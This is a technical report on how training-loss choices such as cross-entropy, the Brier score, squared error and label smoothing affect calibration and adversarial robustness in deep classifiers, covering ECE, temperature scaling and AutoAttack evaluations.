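# How changes to the training loss affect robustness and calibration in deep networks

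## Loss functions and how calibration and robustness are measured

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss function, which compares these probabilities with the correct label and returns a larger number when the prediction is worse. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy. Researchers have altered it in many ways, sometimes to improve accuracy but often to improve calibration or robustness. Calibration is how closely a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Robustness is how well its predictions stay accurate when the inputs change, whether because an attacker altered them or because the data have drifted from the training set.

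A network can be accurate without being calibrated or robust. It can be right 90% of the time while reporting 99% confidence in every answer. It can also do very well on ordinary photographs but fail on nearly all of them once someone changes each pixel by an amount too small to notice.

### One training step

For a given input, the last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logit z_k for class k. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

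p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the correct class y. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is correct.

Training then needs the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each logit. For cross-entropy, the gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the label, where the label is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. In the example, with the first class correct, the gradient is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the first logit and lowers the other two, each in proportion to the error in its predicted probability. The chain rule uses these three numbers to compute the gradient for the weights. It can also compute the gradient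 for the input pixels, which attacks on networks use. The gradient shrinks as p_y approaches 1, but for finite logits it never reaches zero.

Most changes to the loss alter one of three things.

The first is the target. If the label changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the gradient in the example becomes (−0.235, 0.195, 0.040). The gradient on the correct logit is smaller in magnitude, and the full gradient now reaches zero at finite logits, where the probabilities equal the softened target. If the correct class's probability rises above 0.9, the gradient on its logit changes sign and training pushes the probability back down.

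Another option is to weight each example differently. A weight of 3 triples the example's gradient on every logit and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Any loss that depends only on p_y and falls as p_y rises also preserves these ratios, because by the chain rule its gradient on the logits is a positive multiple of the probabilities minus the label. Reweighting therefore changes which examples dominate the summed gradient, but not the direction of any single example's gradient on its own logits.

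The third option is to add a penalty, or regulariser, λR to the loss, where the strength coefficient λ sets how much R counts. The gradient of this term adds to that of cross-entropy, and R can involve quantities that cross-entropy does not directly measure, such as the size of the weights or how fast the output changes as the input moves. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) groups most training-time changes under regularisation and contrasts them with methods that act after training. This report uses a finer split because the three kinds of change affect the gradient differently. Worst-case training, another large family, can leave the loss formula unchanged and change the input at which training evaluates it.

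### Proper losses

Some losses reward honest probabilities and others do not. A loss is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, write the condition as

E[ℓ(u, Y)] ≥ E[ℓ(v, Y)] when Y follows the distribution v.

A loss is proper if, when outcomes follow a distribution v, reporting any other distribution u gives an expected loss at least as high as reporting v. It is strictly proper if the expected loss is strictly higher for every u other than v.

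Suppose that on days of a certain kind it rains 70% of the time. The average cross-entropy is 0.61 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.76 for a forecast of 0.9. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averages 0.21 and 0.25 for the same forecasts. (With several classes, the squared differences are summed over all of them, and some authors then divide by the number of classes.) Both losses are strictly proper, meaning that the expected loss is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probability. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper. It averages 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.34 for 0.9 and 0.30 for 1, so a forecaster minimizes it by claiming certainty. Error rate is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast above 0.5 leads to the same decision and hence the same score.

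The two strictly proper losses differ in how heavily they penalise extreme mistakes. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, describes a system that assigns probability zero to a tumour in a patient who has one. The penalty for that error is infinite under cross-entropy but bounded under the Brier score. Ferrer prefers cross-entropy for this reason, at least where rare confident errors could do serious harm.

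Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so a network that reached the loss's true minimum with unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated. But real networks are trained on finite datasets, and they overfit.

### Calibration, ECE and temperature scaling

The usual definition of calibration comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). A prediction's confidence is its largest softmax probability. A network is calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of its predictions with confidence p are correct. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 should be correct. This is weaker than requiring every entry of the probability vector to be accurate, since it ignores how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

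A test set seldom contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so the standard measure groups them. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.95, and 51 of those are right, which is an accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.10. The other 40 have confidence 0.70, and 28 are right, so the gap there is zero. ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A reliability diagram shows the same information as a picture, with accuracy plotted against confidence. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. (Wang's survey has this the wrong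 way round.)

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is cross-entropy measured on held-out data, usually averaged over examples. It requires no binning, and it uses the probability the network assigned to the correct class even when the network ranked another class first.

Recalibration can often reduce miscalibration with little computation. It uses held-out data to adjust a trained network's probabilities without changing the weights. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one positive number T before the softmax. At T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.665 to 0.506. A very large T flattens the probabilities towards uniform, and a T close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the top class. T is chosen to minimise cross-entropy on the held-out set. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show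 that this is an easy, convex problem in the inverse temperature 1/T. Because T is positive, the order of the classes stays the same and so does accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. If the held-out set is so small that the network makes no errors on it, fitting pushes T towards zero and makes overconfidence worse.

A single temperature cannot always correct every confidence level. If the example above were a two-class problem, a temperature of 1.7 would lower the 0.95 group to its correct value of 0.85, but it would also lower the 0.70 group, which was already correct, to 0.62. Still, much of the miscalibration in practice is overall over- or underconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models and found that differences in average confidence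 hid consistent patterns between model families, which appeared only after temperature scaling. Similarly, if a new training loss beats cross-entropy on ECE before recalibration but not after it, fitting a single temperature could have produced the same gain.

### Where ECE misleads

ECE has well-documented faults, and they matter here because so many papers on training losses rest their case on it.

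The most basic problem is that a useless set of confidences can have a perfect ECE. In the example, 79 of the 100 predictions are right. Replacing every confidence with 0.79 lowers ECE from 0.06 to zero, but the output no longer distinguishes the group that is right 85% of the time from the group that is right 70% of the time. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this on a widely downloaded vision transformer, a type of image network, with photographs from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They estimated the network's accuracy on 10,000 images, used that number as the confidence of every prediction on 40,000 others, and spread the rest of the probability evenly over the remaining classes.

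| Version of the network | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 85.14% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Same confidence for every input | 85.14% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant does much better than temperature scaling if only accuracy and ECE are reported, but the trick is obvious from its NLL and Brier score. Chidambaram and Ge do not claim that published methods cheat this way, and they note that later work has corroborated many of the influential findings that rested on ECE and accuracy. But a milder version of the trick would be hard to spot in a paper that reports only those two metrics.

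ECE also depends on the bins, because opposite errors can cancel within a coarse bin. If 34 of the 40 predictions at confidence 0.70 in the example were right, the first group would be overconfident by 0.10 and the second underconfident by 0.15, giving an ECE of 0.12 with two bins. With one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.85, so ECE would be zero.

Fine bins cause a different problem because each holds few predictions, which makes the measured gap noisy. Ten perfectly calibrated predictions at confidence 0.5 will usually not include exactly five correct ones, and the average gap from chance alone is 0.12. At confidence 0.95 it is 0.06. This noise biases the measured calibration error upward, by an amount that depends on the network's accuracy. For the squared gap in a bin of n predictions, Minderer and colleagues derived a bias of (1/n)(Var[A] + Var[C] − 2Cov[A, C]),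 where A is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, and C is the confidence. Higher accuracy lowers this bias because it usually means a smaller Var[A], and because confidence tracks correctness more closely in more accurate models, which raises the covariance. In Minderer and colleagues' data, the effect was large enough to reverse a conclusion. As classification error increased across a family of ImageNet models after temperature scaling, ECE rose under one bin count and fell under another.

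Better estimators help, up to a point. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give a limit for the squared version of ECE in two-class problems. If a network's outputs cover an interval around 0.5, then for any estimator there are data distributions that make its average wrong by about 0.125 or more, however large the test set. The difficult cases are those in which calibration swings wildly between neighbouring confidences, and ordinary classifiers probably do not behave like that. Berta and colleagues avoid bins by fitting a recalibration function on part of the data and measuring how far it lowers a suitable proper loss on the rest. The result is, on average, a lower bound on the true calibration error. (The part of a proper loss that even the best recalibration cannot remove is the refinement error.)

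Ferrer comes close to saying that ECE should be dropped altogether. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) recommends using calibration metrics only during development, to help decide whether a system needs a recalibration stage, and judging the finished system by proper losses. That seems right for choosing a system to deploy, but comparing training losses is slightly different because NLL depends on both calibration and accuracy. Minderer and colleagues found NLL and classification error so strongly correlated that differences in calibration stood out only after they subtracted the part of NLL that error predicts. A training loss that improves only accuracy will usually lower NLL too. The sensible minimum is therefore to report accuracy, ECE and NLL, before and after temperature scaling.

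In selective classification, the system answers when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, for example by passing the case to a doctor. Calibration can matter less than accuracy in this setting. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks from the same family, one with an error rate lower by 0.08 and the other with an ECE lower by 0.009. The more accurate network had the lower total cost at all abstention rates up to 70%.

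### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a small allowed limit, so that the network misclassifies it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define this limit as a maximum distance ε between the altered input and the original. The most common distance, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of a digital image. On ImageNet it is 4/255. A second distance, ℓ2, is the straight-line distance over all pixels, with a usual limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

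Robust accuracy is the fraction of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes any network look robust.

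For years the standard attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes a step that increases the loss, moves the result back inside the limit if necessary, and repeats. PGD can fail when the probability on the correct class is almost exactly 1. The formula from the start of this section, probabilities minus label, then gives a value so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. In its original form, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. They then divided the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, and the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Much of the apparent robustness had come from large logits. This is a case of gradient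 masking, in which a defence makes the gradients less useful to the attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. A change to the training loss that inflates the logits can therefore make a network appear more robust than it is.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built in response, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the inputs that the earlier attacks failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling the logits doesn't affect. The third attack searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the network's decision. The fourth uses no gradients and queries the network with candidate changes. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but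 two networks, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13.

AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses 98 CIFAR-10 networks that RobustBench has scored with AutoAttack at the 8/255 limit. A typical entry on the RobustBench leaderboard, from 2020, has 88.25% accuracy on clean images and 60.04% under attack. RobustBench excludes networks whose gradients are zero by construction, that behave randomly, or that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks can fail on these networks even when they are no more robust. Researchers still need to tailor attacks to the particular defence when they test these or other unusual designs.

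### Shifted data, unfamiliar inputs and small groups

Distribution shift is a difference between training and deployment data in which the classes stay the same, and it can occur without an attacker. Several test sets measure how well ImageNet classifiers handle it. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as blur, pixelation and compression at five severities; ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by repeating the original procedure; ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions; and ImageNet-A contains natural images that an earlier network misclassified. The usual ImageNet-C score is an average over corruption types and severities, whereas robust accuracy is accuracy under the worst change to each input within a set limit. A network can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

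Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a separate task from classification under distribution shift. The system should flag inputs that belong to none of the training classes, such as a picture of a lorry given to a classifier of dog breeds. Under distribution shift, the system should still give the right class, with suitable confidence. The literature uses these terms loosely. Minderer and colleagues, for instance, call ImageNet-C an out-of-distribution benchmark, although all its classes are training classes.

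An OOD detector assigns each input a score, in the simplest case the network's confidence. The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting half, so random scores give 0.5. If three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and AUROC is 0.83.

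AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to assess calibration or choose a threshold. For the same reason, temperature scaling doesn't change the AUROC of the predicted probability in a two-class problem. With more classes, it can change the AUROC of the top confidence, because a new temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher top confidence.

An average can also hide poor performance on one part of the data. Worst-group accuracy divides the test set into groups, for example by class and background, and reports the lowest accuracy among them. If a network is right on 97% of 900 images of cows on grass and on 60% of 100 images of cows on sand, its average accuracy is 93.3% and its worst-group accuracy is 60%. To use this measure, someone must define the groups and label the test images by group. The measure is also noisy when the smallest group is small.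 With 100 images and a true accuracy of 60%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points.

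## Why cross-entropy training produces overconfident networks

Many networks trained with cross-entropy are overconfident on new data, even though cross-entropy is strictly proper, meaning that the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. This happens because training lowers the loss on the training examples, and a large network can classify nearly all of those correctly, so the calibrated confidence on the training set is close to 100%.

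To see the pressure this creates, multiply all the logits by a factor c, which amounts to multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by c. At c = 1, the loss on one example changes with c at the rate

Σ_k p_k z_k − z_y

As the logits are scaled up, the loss changes at a rate equal to the average logit, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the logit of the correct class. If the correct class has the largest logit, the average is smaller and the rate is negative. So once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the logits always lowers the training loss, and no finite set of weights minimises it. For example, doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0 lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 if the first class is correct, but raises it from 2.41 to 4.14 if the third class is correct. Misclassified examples like the second case would limit the logits, but a network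 with no training errors has none in its training set.

Suppose a two-class network correctly classifies every training example but only 90% of test inputs, and the gap between its two logits is the same size on every input.

| Logit gap | Confidence | Training loss | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.20 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

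Test accuracy is 90% in every row. Test NLL is lowest at a gap of 2.20, where confidence equals test accuracy, but the training loss keeps falling as the gap grows further. On both the training and test sets, the average loss changes with the gap at a rate equal to confidence minus accuracy on that set. Training with cross-entropy, a proper loss, therefore pushes confidence towards accuracy on the training set.

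Real networks show the same split. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a small residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-10 with four optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates. All four produced a training accuracy of at least 99.5% and a training ECE of at most 0.006. On test images, accuracy was between 75% and 85%, and ECE ranged from 0.020 to 0.081 depending on the optimiser.

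*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that cross-entropy training can produce overconfidence in logistic regression, which is a two-class network with a single layer. The proof covers a model trained on noisy labels, with more parameters than training examples. Even the best possible classifier makes errors on new data in this setting, but the model can still fit every training label. As gradient descent continues, the direction of the weight vector converges while its length grows without limit. Test NLL goes to infinity, and the average squared gap between predicted and true probabilities stays above a positive constant. If gradient descent stops at a suitable step, this gap shrinks to zero as the training set grows. That step depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, and the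 theorem doesn't show how to find it.

Wu and colleagues also relate early stopping to an ℓ2 penalty, usually called weight decay in deep learning, which adds the squared length of the weight vector to the loss. At matching strengths, the two methods give weight vectors at most 45 degrees apart, with lengths that differ by a factor between about 0.6 and 3.4. This suggests that weight decay should also limit overconfidence. Guo and colleagues found that it did in a 110-layer ResNet, where calibration kept improving as they raised the weight decay well past the value that gave the best accuracy.

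### Calibration error and refinement error

A network can have a higher test NLL than another and still classify more accurately. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test NLL rose during the later part of training while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was becoming both more overconfident and better at telling the classes apart, and NLL is affected by both changes.

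A proper loss splits exactly into two terms that separate them. Let f(X) be the network's prediction for input X, and let C be the true distribution of labels among all inputs that receive that same prediction. Then

E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = E[d(f(X), C)] + E[e(C)]

The first term is the calibration error, where d is the extra expected loss from reporting f(X) when the labels follow C. For cross-entropy, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for the Brier score it is the squared distance. The second term is the refinement error, the expected loss that remains when the forecast is C itself. For cross-entropy, e(C) is the entropy of C.

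In the two-class example, C gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9 at every gap, so the refinement error is 0.325 in every row. The rest of the loss is calibration error, which is zero at a gap of 2.20 and 0.182 at a gap of 5.

Refinement error also shows the drawback of giving every input the same confidence. If the 100 predictions in the earlier ECE example are two-class predictions, replacing every confidence with 0.79 removes the calibration error but raises the refinement error from 0.498 to 0.514, because it merges two groups the network had separated.

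The decomposition dates from 1963, when Frederick Sanders introduced it for the Brier score in meteorology. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, rewrite it in a form that is easier to measure. They prove that the refinement error equals the lowest loss obtainable by applying some function g to the network's predictions:

refinement error = min over g of E[ℓ(g(f(X)), Y)]

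The calibration error is the amount by which the best recalibration function g lowers the loss. Fitting g on held-out data therefore gives estimates of both.

Temperature scaling leaves refinement error unchanged because the scaling can be reversed. How much calibration error it removes depends on the data. Berta and colleagues show that it removes all calibration error for a linear classifier when the two classes are equally common and follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance and opposite means. In this setting, refinement error depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while calibration error also depends on its length. Temperature scaling rescales the weight vector by a single number fitted after training, so it can correct excessive length but not a poor direction.

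Wu and colleagues show that the classifier's direction can also get worse. In some noisy problems, any linear classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best possible error rate, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many. But the test error of Guo and colleagues' ResNet fell late in training. For networks like that one, stopping early enough to prevent overconfidence would have reduced accuracy.

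### Refine, then calibrate

Practitioners usually save the network after each epoch, or pass through the training data, and keep the version with the lowest loss on a validation set. Berta and colleagues argue that this is a poor compromise, because calibration error and refinement error usually reach their minima at different epochs. In their main illustration, an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, calibration error started to rise while refinement error was still falling. The epoch with the lowest total loss came too late for calibration and too early for refinement. (They turned off weight decay in that run to make the effect larger.)

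One remedy is to ignore calibration error when choosing which epoch to keep, then correct it after training. After each epoch, the method fits a temperature on the validation set and records the validation loss after scaling, which estimates refinement error. It keeps the epoch with the lowest scaled loss and applies that epoch's temperature. This adds little computation per epoch.

Berta and colleagues tested this by training two networks ten times each on every one of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Both results columns below give test NLL after temperature scaling, so the difference between them comes only from the choice of epoch.

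| Dataset | Network | Lowest validation loss | Lowest validation loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gain is 2% to 4% on the CIFAR datasets and close to zero on SVHN. It is clearest on CIFAR-100, where the difference is well outside the reported uncertainty. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed on the other datasets. The improvements are modest, but they require no change to the loss or the network.

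Simpler stopping rules recover part of the benefit. With ResNet-18, keeping the epoch with the best validation accuracy gave an NLL of 1.001 on CIFAR-100, about halfway between the two rules in the table, but it did worse than both on SVHN. Stopping on the Brier score matched the new rule on CIFAR-10 but gave almost no gain on CIFAR-100. The Brier score is a reasonable substitute because it is less sensitive to overconfidence. In the two-class example, increasing the gap from 2.20 to 5 raises cross-entropy by 56% and the Brier score by only 10%.

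Berta and colleagues also tried the method on 196 tabular datasets. The results were noisy on small datasets, and the method helped only when there were at least about 10,000 examples, 1,600 of them used for validation. Calibration error also does not always reach its minimum before refinement error. In their analysis of logistic regression, the order reverses when only a few of many features are informative.

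### When minimising a proper loss does give calibration

The decomposition implies that, for a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs lowers the expected loss. This is a much weaker requirement than reaching the global minimum, since a calibrated predictor may still be far from the true probabilities. But no one can check it with finite data, because it covers every possible function, including discontinuous ones.

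*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves an approximate version that needs only simple functions. Labels y are 0 or 1, and a predictor f(x) gives the probability that y is 1. The allowed adjustments replace f(x) with f(x) + η(f(x)), where the result must stay between 0 and 1 and η must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning its output never changes by more than its input does. The post-processing gap, pGap, is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that such an adjustment can achieve.

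To measure calibration without bins, they use the smooth calibration error, smCE. This is the largest value of E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))] over all 1-Lipschitz functions η with values between −1 and 1. It is large when the errors lean in a consistent direction over some range of predictions. The theorem is

smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 smCE

For example, if no simple adjustment lowers the squared loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Conversely, if the smooth calibration error is 0.01, no simple adjustment lowers the loss by more than 0.02.

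The left-hand inequality has a short proof. For any allowed η, let β = E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))]. Adding βη(f(x)) to every prediction changes the expected squared loss by −2β² + β²E[η²], which is a reduction of at least β² because |η| ≤ 1. Clipping the new predictions to the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase the loss. For cross-entropy, Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar pair of inequalities in which the adjustments act on the logits.

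The condition can fail because the model is too rigid. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one input feature, in which class 0 is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and class 1 evenly from −1 to 3. With equally common classes, the true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, exactly 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so it is badly miscalibrated even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss. Deep networks are more flexible, since a few extra layers can represent any of the simple adjustments. Błasiok and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that ordinary training finds such improvements when they exist.

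The condition can also fail because of overfitting, since the theorem concerns the expected loss on new data rather than the training loss. At a gap of 5 in the two-class example, dividing the logits by 2.27 would lower test NLL from 0.507 to 0.325, so the network is far from satisfying the condition. But it would also raise the training loss from 0.007 to 0.105, so further training will not produce this change.

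### From small networks to pretrained ones

This kind of overfitting is consistent with how calibration has changed as networks have grown. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, an older five-layer network, closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but much too confident. ECE grew when they made networks deeper or wider, and when they added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier. They did not claim that these changes caused the miscalibration, but the link with size is expected, because a network too small to fit its training set keeps making training errors, and those errors limit its logits.

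Many recent models are trained on so much data that they see each example only once. Every batch is new to the model, so the loss on it is an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen data. An adjustment that lowers the training loss should therefore lower the loss on unseen data too. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as the reason models pretrained on very large datasets are often well calibrated without any correction.

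The evidence from image models is more mixed. Minderer and colleagues found that several model families pretrained on large datasets were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had studied. These included the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions, and BiT, a family of ResNets. But pretraining BiT on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million had no consistent effect on its calibration, and longer pretraining made it more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. At equal accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT models of any size, which suggests that architecture is part of the explanation. Nearly all these models were also trained further on ImageNet before the test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a single pass over the data.

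Fine-tuning a pretrained model for a particular task often means making several passes over a small dataset, which recreates the conditions for overconfidence. Berta and colleagues cite several studies in which well-calibrated models, including language models, became miscalibrated when fine-tuned.

### Squared error with and without softmax

Some papers describe squared error as a proper loss for classification and others say it isn't, because the term refers to different losses. Squared error between softmax probabilities and the label is the Brier score, as *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) points out, and the Brier score is strictly proper. Morosini and colleagues, who write that squared error is not proper, fitted it to the network's raw outputs and applied softmax only afterwards to get a confidence.

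That procedure makes a network severely underconfident. The loss on an example is zero when the raw output is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With K classes, softmax turns these outputs into a confidence of e/(e + K − 1), which is 0.23 for 10 classes and 0.027 for 100. In *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023) trained a network this way on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 97.7% and its ECE was 0.75, which implies an average confidence of about 0.23.

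The error comes from the softmax step. According to *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021), a classifier trained with squared error already estimates the class probability η in its raw output. Under cross-entropy, the ideal output in a two-class problem is log(η/(1 − η)), which softmax correctly converts back to η. But if a squared-error classifier outputs the correct probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, softmax changes them to 0.69 and 0.31.

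Hui and colleagues reduced the underconfidence by raising the target for the correct class from 1 to 10, which lifts the highest achievable confidence with 100 classes to 0.996. On CIFAR-100 this gave an ECE of 0.127, compared with 0.179 for cross-entropy. They also proposed a hybrid loss, squentropy, which adds the average squared logit of the incorrect classes to cross-entropy. It had a lower ECE than both cross-entropy and squared error on 26 of 32 tasks, including CIFAR-100, where its ECE was 0.109. These figures are from before recalibration, so fitting a temperature might remove much of the difference.

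Training with the true Brier score avoids the softmax mistake but doesn't prevent the overfitting. Once every training example is classified correctly, larger logits still lower the Brier score, as they do cross-entropy, but the Brier score's gradient shrinks faster. At a logit gap of 5 in the two-class example, its gradient with respect to the gap is about 75 times smaller than that of cross-entropy.

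## Label smoothing and penalties on confidence

Label smoothing keeps the logits from growing without bound under cross-entropy by giving the loss a minimum at finite logit values. Szegedy and colleagues introduced it in 2016 to improve the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier, and it is still widely used. *probly* (2026), a library for machine learning with uncertainty estimates, includes it among its benchmark calibration methods with a smoothing strength of 0.1.

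The method mixes each label with the uniform distribution over the K classes. At strength α, the target for class k is

target_k = (1 − α) y_k + α/K

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. With ten classes and a strength of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The probabilities match this target, and the gradient reaches zero, when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91, or about 4.5. With 1,000 classes the best gap is about 9.1, and the confidence there is again close to 0.90.

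Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the smoothed loss splits into two parts:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(label, p) + α · CE(uniform, p)

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy with a lower weight. The second is lowest when all classes have equal probability, so it pulls every prediction towards the uniform distribution. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, write the same loss in terms of logits:

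loss = CE(label, p) + α (z_y − z̄)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit and z̄ is the average logit. Smoothing is therefore equivalent to penalizing the gap between them. The penalty's slope is constant, while the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as p_y approaches 1, so the two balance at some finite gap.

Label smoothing makes the loss improper, meaning that predicting the true class probabilities no longer minimizes it. If the true probabilities for an input are π, the loss with smoothing strength α and K classes is lowest at (1 − α)π + α/K. For example, if one of ten classes has a true probability of 0.99, the prediction that minimizes the loss at α = 0.1 gives that class 0.901. With unlimited data and perfect training, a smoothed network would therefore be underconfident almost everywhere. Smoothing improves calibration because this bias offsets overconfidence from overfitting, so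 the right strength depends on how much the network overfits.

In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2022) show the effect of setting the strength too high, using a 50-layer ResNet trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Strength | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 65.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.032 | 65.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 65.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.121 | 65.4% |
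| 0.3 | 0.180 | 65.6% |

Most of the calibration error at high strengths is probably underconfidence caused by the smoothed targets. At 65% accuracy, smoothing should lower an otherwise calibrated network's average confidence by about 0.065 for each 0.1 of strength. The expected ECE for the last three rows is therefore 0.065, 0.13 and 0.195, which is close to what Liu and colleagues measured.

### Clustered logits

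Accuracy hardly changes in the same table. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) offers a reason, based on linear two-class classifiers trained with a convex penalty on the logit, such as label smoothing. With this penalty, every training example has the same best logit z*, and training pulls the logits toward it. The direction of the weight vector determines how tightly the logits can cluster relative to their average, and its length then brings the cluster close to z*.

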